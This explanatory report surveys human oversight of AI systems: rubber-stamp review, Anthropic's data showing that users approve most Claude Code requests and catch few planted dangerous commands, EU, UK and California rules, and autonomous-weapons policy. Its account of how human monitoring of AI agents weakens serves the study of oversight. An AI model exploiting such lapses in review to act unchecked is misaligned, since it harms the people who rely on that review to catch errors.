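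In another case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, for hours at a time. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people can't do this. Elish's concept applies when the operator's share of the blame is much larger than her share of the control, even if she is partly at fault.

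### How people supervise AI agents

An AI agent can ask for approval dozens of times in an hour, which makes careful review harder still. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default it asks permission for each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

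Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user stops it. Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step (in the loop) to intervening when something goes wrong (on the loop).

These figures also have less reassuring explanations. An agent that doesn't wait for approval may work longer in each turn, giving the user more chances to interrupt. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. And not every interruption is a correction. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

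People were also less involved in the harder work. Among companies and developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but that only helps when the model detects its own uncertainty. Claude did the classifying for the study, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

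The February study did not measure how many errors users caught. Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are safe, so a test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a software website that describes Anthropic's test, the testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

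Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Users may therefore read one plan for a whole job more carefully than fifty requests to approve small steps, although they can also reject a sound plan because they want something else. Anthropic used its results to justify making automatic approval the default for most of its subscribers, so an independent test would be useful.

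### When does review help?

Reviewers do better when they have time to examine the case as well as the recommendation. In a 2022 experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, people were less likely to stick with an AI system's wrong answer when they had longer to decide. The fall in the catch rate after 50 requests also suggests a limit on how many decisions one person should review at a stretch. A hospital might benefit more from having a radiologist spend the afternoon on 20 doubtful scans than on approving 200 bookings.

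Extra time is of little use to a reviewer who has nothing to check the recommendation against. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and co-authors, in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. The best bail judges also relied on facts outside the algorithm, but the weaker judges had the same facts and made worse decisions with them. Most reviewers therefore need independent information, but it is not enough by itself. One way to protect it is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this and similar techniques reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, though people liked the techniques less.

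Reviewers with outside information and the power to overrule a recommendation have caught a real system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A software fault gave some families the wrong score. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could consult the caller's account and the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting the score.

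People with formal power over a decision don't always use it well, as the bail judges show, and public pressure doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a contested election, judges facing the vote were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. An employer that wants reviewers to refuse bad recommendations should therefore judge them on whether their decisions were right rather than on how often they agree with the system.

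An organisation needs to test its reviewers. Results identified the best 10% of bail judges, whereas experience and job title would not have. Where results take years to appear, an organisation can plant cases with known answers, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether staff notice. Bainbridge warned against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. To avoid this, the organisation needs to tell staff straight afterwards which errors it planted. Bainbridge also recommended regular practice by hand or in a simulator, and thought that the most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

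A test must include many correct decisions as well as errors. An official who overturns 2% of correct decisions has a 13% chance of overturning none in a test with 100 of them, so the agency could mistake her for someone who never overturns a correct decision. With 1,000 correct decisions, she would overturn about 20, and the agency could compare that number with the number of errors she caught.

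## What do laws and military rules require?

Few laws require a person to approve every decision that an AI system makes. EU data protection law prohibits most fully automated decisions with serious effects, but it has exceptions. The EU's AI Act will require the makers of risky systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. A new California law requires a person to check the evidence before an employer fires someone mainly because software recommended it. Weapons rules are vaguer. American military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and governments have not agreed on a treaty.

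### When a credit score is already the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

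The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

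The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's view, nobody would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

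Under this ruling, a loan officer's signature on every refusal doesn't exempt the score from Article 22. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the scores. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score presumably refuses "almost all" of them, and one that refuses 60 presumably doesn't, but the Court set no threshold in between.

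The ruling also leaves open what happens inside a single organisation. A hospital that runs its own scan-reading system can't shift responsibility to an outside agency, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise in the same way. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are more directly relevant. They state that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A radiologist who approves two hundred bookings without opening the images probably doesn't meet that standard.

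Article 22 sets a stricter test for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. If the hospital let the system book biopsies without any approval, and the booking counted as a significant decision, the hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The GDPR mostly protects the person whom a decision affects. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties towards the people who supervise the system. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit assessment, law enforcement and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate,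 those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

The supplier of the scan-reading system might therefore have to tell the radiologist that the system often mistakes implants for tumours, and give her a way to cancel a booking. Article 26 of the Act also requires the hospital to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

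Together these duties come close to meaningful human control, since they cover information, ability and authority. Their weak point is that Article 14 sets no minimum time per case, though a regulator could argue that ten seconds per scan isn't effective oversight. Article 14 also doesn't require the overseer to approve each result, so a person on the loop could satisfy it.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only one in a hundred. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because a lookalike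 who fools one checker is likely to fool the other.

The two-person rule also has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can set the rule aside for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest.

None of these AI Act duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The EU's legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. For the uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, credit assessment and biometric identification, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. They were due on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products already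 covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. If a private hospital starts using a scan-reading system before the August 2028 date, the high-risk rules will generally apply to that system only once its design changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

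### Looser rules in Britain, and a check on firing in California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced the British version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new one permits most of them if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can therefore refuse a loan automatically without showing that automation was necessary for the contract. The tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so hospitals gain little from the change.

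The British Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording addresses rubber-stamping by employees more directly than Article 22 does. But the Act lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so a future government could weaken or strengthen the test without passing a new Act.

California has moved the other way on decisions to discipline or fire employees. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. It may rely "primarily" on one if it directs a human to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading,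 the employer may not use the output for the decision. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the act more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. In a legal case, once someone shows that the employer used such a system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty of $500 per violation would not by itself deter a large company, but plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages.

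Suppose a warehouse's software ranks a worker as the slowest on her shift and recommends dismissal, but her handheld scanner had failed to record half of the items she scanned. A manager could discover the fault by interviewing her supervisor. But the statute also allows him to corroborate the decision using the data behind the ranking, which would show the same low count. He could therefore carry out the human check the law requires without any independent information.

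Lawyers also expect disputes over the phrase "primarily relies", which the statute does not define, as the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Because the enacted law does not cover hiring, a Californian employer can still reject a job applicant automatically without breaking it.

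### "Human judgment" and "human control" over weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The laws of war already apply to such weapons, so armed forces using them must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. No treaty specifically requires human control over each attack.

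The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from these reviews, and the deputy secretary can waive them when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

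Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the rival phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The choice of phrase can affect whether a weapon is considered acceptable. For example, a drone might circle over a battlefield for two hours and attack any vehicle that emits a certain radar signal. Under the American wording, it may be enough that a commander judged beforehand that the area, time and type of target were suitable. Many supporters of meaningful human control would also ask whether she could predict the drone's effects and call it off if a school bus stopped beside the target.

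American officials argued in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that the word "control" can be misleading. A soldier who aims a gun by hand controls it but may judge the target badly, while a guided missile may carry out a commander's intention more accurately. The argument is reasonable, but "appropriate" is so flexible that the standard is hard to break. Drafts from the UN's expert group have tried to combine the two ideas as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves much the same room to disagree about what a given context requires.

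The 2023 directive still governed American policy in June 2026, but a presidential memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in September, so anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check whether it has been replaced. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the definitions updated because people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

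Other American documents already anticipate less human involvement. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the guidance describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The guidance adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements can both be true because the official described present practice and the guidance looks ahead.

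### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to run weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence.

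The department replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not dictate how the military operates. But "all lawful purposes" would have covered more than the department said it wanted, because neither American law nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits autonomous weapons outright. Anthropic was asking for a contractual limit instead of a policy that the department can rewrite.

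On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while the challenge to it continued. These cases concern whether the government may exclude a supplier this way, so they can't settle how much human control a weapon needs.

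OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at about the same time. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because this restriction depends on department policy, a looser version of Directive 3000.09 could weaken it without any change to the contract.

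### The UN weapons talks and the statement on nuclear weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Before it met, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on governments to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

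Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN committee had supported a call to negotiate an instrument the month before.

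Support on that scale was not enough because the convention works by consensus, which lets a few states block a proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, says that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules.

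China and the United States found it easier to agree about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement isn't a treaty, provides no way to check compliance, and covers only the decision itself. The United States had already gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Including the information matters because a president could personally order a launch after trusting a false warning from a machine.

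### Who must be able to do what, and when

| Rule | Who | What they must be able to do | At what point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person affected | Obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision | After an automated decision based on a contract or consent | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The person affected | Do the same, and learn that the decision was made | After a significant automated decision | Passed in 2025 |
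| AI Act, Article 14 | The people who oversee a high-risk system | Understand, override and stop it | While it is in use | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Two trained people with authority | Separately confirm a biometric match | Before anyone acts on the match | From December 2027, with exceptions |
| California's SB 947 | A human whom the employer directs | Corroborate the decision or reject the system's output | Before the employer uses the output to discipline or fire someone | From July 2027 |
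| US Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators | Exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force | Not fixed, and possibly only before launch | 2023 text, under revision since June 2026 |
| US-China statement | Unspecified humans | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Before use | Political statement of 2024 |

These duties assign authority regardless of what a system is called. California's law, for example, covers any computational process that uses methods such as machine learning or data analytics to produce a score or recommendation, if people use it to assist or replace human judgement and it materially affects someone. If a company put an AI "employee" like ALEX-3 on its organisation chart and asked it whom to dismiss, it would count as an automated decision system under the law. The company could not use a second AI employee to corroborate the advice, because the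 statute requires a human to do so.

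## Is practice moving away from full automation?

Practice as a whole is not moving away from full automation. Workers often want to stay involved in their work, and a few companies that replaced people with AI have gone back to hiring people. But companies are giving AI agents more to do and checking fewer of the steps, particularly in software and AI research. Most of this work still isn't fully automated, because someone usually sets the task and can stop it.

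People who claim there is a shift often mix up what companies say, what workers want and what people do with AI. Company forecasts are an especially poor guide. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026.

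### What workers want

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. Workers used the Human Agency Scale to rate how much collaboration each task would need between them and an AI system. Unlike in the ten levels of automation, higher numbers on this scale mean more human involvement.

| Level | How the paper defines it | The answer workers could choose |
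|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input | Limited collaboration |
| H3 | An equal partnership does better than either alone | Moderate collaboration |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration |

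Workers chose H3 most often in 47 of the 104 occupations, and Shao and colleagues take this to mean that many workers want an equal partnership with AI. But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted. A bookkeeper who wishes the software could do the whole job might still choose "moderate" because she expects it to make mistakes. Her answer also doesn't show who would make the final decision.

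Workers also said how much they would want an AI system to do each task if it could do it completely. The average answer was favourable for 46.1% of tasks, and the most common reason was that automation would free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1% of their tasks.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts how much human involvement each task needed with the technology then available. Workers chose more involvement than the experts did for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about 26%. H1 was the experts' most common rating in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents. Employers who follow the experts' ratings may therefore meet resistance from workers. The survey ended in May 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since, so both groups might now answer differently.

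In a survey in Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, about 9,700 Claude users described the economy they hoped for in ten years. Over half hoped for things like collaborating with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so some must have hoped for both. The respondents were regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs and only 12% women, so they don't represent workers in general.

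### How people use Claude

The Economic Index is Anthropic's series of reports on how people use Claude. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations and assigns most of them to one of five patterns. Two count as automation: the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth ("directive"), or hands it over and gives feedback as needed ("feedback loop"). The other three count as augmentation: the user asks for an explanation ("learning"), works through a task with Claude over several rounds ("task iteration"), or asks Claude to check the user's work ("validation").

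Anthropic reports chat separately from its programming interface, or API, through which other software sends requests to Claude.

| Date of the data | Augmentation in chat | Automation in chat | Automation through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet tracked |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Slightly lower | Sharply lower |

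The 2025 chat figures come from Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (January 2026), and those for August were calculated from the changes it reports. Anthropic concluded then that the underlying trend was still towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January, but that the trend was slower than the August figures had suggested. It thought new features, such as memory and file creation, might have encouraged people to work with Claude over several rounds. It had also changed the model that classifies the conversations, which can shift the results a little.

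Chat can look more collaborative because automated work has moved elsewhere. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (March 2026) reports that coding tasks are moving from chat to the API, where Claude Code now accounts for a large share of use. Suppose 50 of 100 chats are automated and 50 are augmented. If programmers move 20 of the automated tasks to Claude Code, 30 of the remaining 80 chats are automated. The automated share of chat falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though people are automating as much as before.

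The growth of Claude Code also makes the API figures hard to compare. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, attributes the fall in API automation to a change in how workflows are classified. This is plausible, because businesses are unlikely to have changed their habits so sharply in three months.

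The main text of the June 2026 edition doesn't give an overall split between automation and augmentation, but it compares how much Claude decides in different products, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more to Claude in Claude Code for the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt.

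Experienced users delegate less in some settings and more in others. In the February data, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier handed over fewer whole tasks than newer users and worked through more tasks with Claude over several rounds. But experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new ones to approve all of the agent's actions automatically.

None of these figures measures full automation, because the classifier has no data on what a person does after the conversation. If a radiologist asks Claude to draft a letter in one go and then checks every line before signing it, the conversation counts as automation. It counts as augmentation if a patient discusses a lump with Claude for half an hour and then cancels a doctor's appointment on its advice. API records show even less, since each contains only one request and one response, with no indication of whether a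 person later approved the result or even looked at it.

### Security analysts who rarely asked for a verdict

In *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), Ronal Singh and colleagues examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months in a security operations centre, where staff investigate signs of computer attacks. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study, reported that only 4% of the queries asked for a direct recommendation, such as whether something was malicious. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), 31% were about understanding or writing computer commands and 22% were about writing or editing text.

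The analysts still made the decisions, but an explanation can influence a decision as much as a recommendation does. If an analyst reads in GPT-4's output that a command secretly copies passwords to another computer, she hardly needs to ask whether it is malicious. The study also covered only one organisation, and the analysts used a chatbot to ask questions, which is very different from giving an agent permission to block an attack.

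Software also does much of the work before an alert reaches an analyst. The survey describes software that filters and ranks alerts and groups related ones before a language model helps the analyst interpret them. An analyst can decide every case she sees and still have no influence over the alerts the filter removed.

Some security centres now also use agents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes the design and use of an agent in a working centre. It also cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. When people wrote summaries with a model's help, it could save them effort, and the summaries were easier to read. That gives a security centre a practical reason to keep an analyst involved in writing summaries, even if it automates earlier steps.

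### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a reversal. In early 2024 it announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it would invest in human support again. Fortune (2025) reports that he told Bloomberg the company had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that he also thought it mattered for the brand that customers know they can always reach a person.

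The reversal was smaller than many headlines suggested. Klarna was testing a group of remote workers who could log in for shifts, much as Uber drivers do. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace other people, the few thousand agents whom Klarna outsourced. Klarna called the pilot "not a step back from automation", as Mousico reports in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*. In November 2025, Klarna said its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than before the supposed reversal.

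Quality was therefore Klarna's main stated reason, and its earlier focus on cost had caused the problem. Publicity may also have mattered, because Klarna was preparing to go public and both announcements attracted attention. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the decision.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed planned job cuts for a different reason. It had misjudged how much work remained, and union pressure made the mistake harder to ignore. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank workers' union challenged the cuts, arguing that call numbers were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the decision, admitting that the jobs had not been redundant.

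Two reversals are too few to show a trend, and both were in customer service. Journalists are also more likely to write about a company that rehires people than about one whose chatbot keeps working as planned.

### Agents in large companies and AI laboratories

Large companies are using AI agents more. In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents from companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. Only about 12% of all respondents reported even the most common use, which was in IT departments.

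These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI. "Scaling" describes how widely a company uses agents, not how much they may do without approval. A hospital that gave every department an agent needing approval for each booking would still count as scaling agents.

Agents are taking on more of the work in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Mint, *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*). Claude leads a task when it carries it from start to finish under human supervision. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so collaboration accounted for at least 64%. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If they are accurate, this is a large move towards full automation in six months, although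 humans still supervise the work.

OpenAI wants to go further and build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it set in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It may miss that date. The company also said that people still set its research priorities, the role that Licklider expected people to keep "at least in the early years".

### Pressures for and against human approval

In "The Turing Trap" (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that societies should put more effort into AI that augments people. A worker loses bargaining power when a machine can do everything she does, and the machine's owners can keep most of the gains. If the machine instead makes her more productive at something it can't do alone, her employer still needs her, and she can ask for a share. Augmentation also lets people do new things. Brynjolfsson points out that if the ancient Greeks had automated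 all the work of their day, they would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines or jet travel.

He expects the market to produce too little augmentation. Researchers like the challenge of matching human abilities, managers see an obvious saving when a machine replaces a worker, and American tax law generally taxes wages more heavily than investment in machines. His argument is mainly a case for changing those incentives. It doesn't show that a person should approve every decision, because a worker can be well paid and productive while software makes many of the decisions around her.

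The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that competition discourages requiring human approval. Some people had hoped to make AI safe with "tool AIs", which offer information or advice and leave the action to a person. Gwern thinks such systems will lose to agents for two reasons. A person takes time and costs money, so a company can act faster and more cheaply without one. An agent can also become more capable by choosing its own actions, such as which data to collect or which calculation to try next, and learning from the results.

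Anthropic's experience shows how strong the pressure to remove people can be. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directed by the company's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry-level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people.

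An agent that waits for 80 minutes of a 100-minute session could finish the same work in a fifth of the time if it never had to wait. Anthropic could gain at most that much speed by removing approvals, because some of the waiting is for new instructions. Waiting also causes little delay overall if an employee can run several agents at once and turn to whichever one requires her input.

Competition can also favour checking, since mistakes lose a company customers and money, as Klarna found. Workers can also refuse to give up their role. Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies that use its products, and Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes one company that tried to double its expert reviewers' output by automating approvals. The reviewers resisted, and managers considered offering them gift cards to cooperate.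 Gwern's argument is strongest where speed decides who wins and neither customers nor regulators insist on a human check.

### Different tasks are moving in different directions

Routine office work and coding are moving towards automation. People interviewed at the 58 companies described 100 internal tools they had built with AI, 80 of which automated tasks previously done by hand. Software can often check this work easily, by running tests on code or comparing an invoice with an order, so companies have less need for a person to inspect each result. The companies were Anthropic's customers, and the sample was not statistically representative.

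Ease of checking can't fully explain which tasks get automated. Between November 2025 and February 2026, automated trading and market monitoring at least doubled its share of Claude's API use, although a bad trade can be expensive and hard to undo. Traders compete on speed, so a firm that waits for approval may lose the trade. Sales outreach, such as drafting emails to potential customers, also at least doubled its share, but a mistake there usually costs much less.

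Companies are dividing customer service by type of call. They can automate answers to simple questions and keep people for complaints and distressed customers. Sometimes automation doesn't replace a human decision. For example, one dental office in the interviews uses an AI agent to answer late-night calls that previously went to voicemail.

High-stakes work can become more automated while a person keeps the final decision. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. A radiologist still read every scan, but many scans no longer got a second reading.
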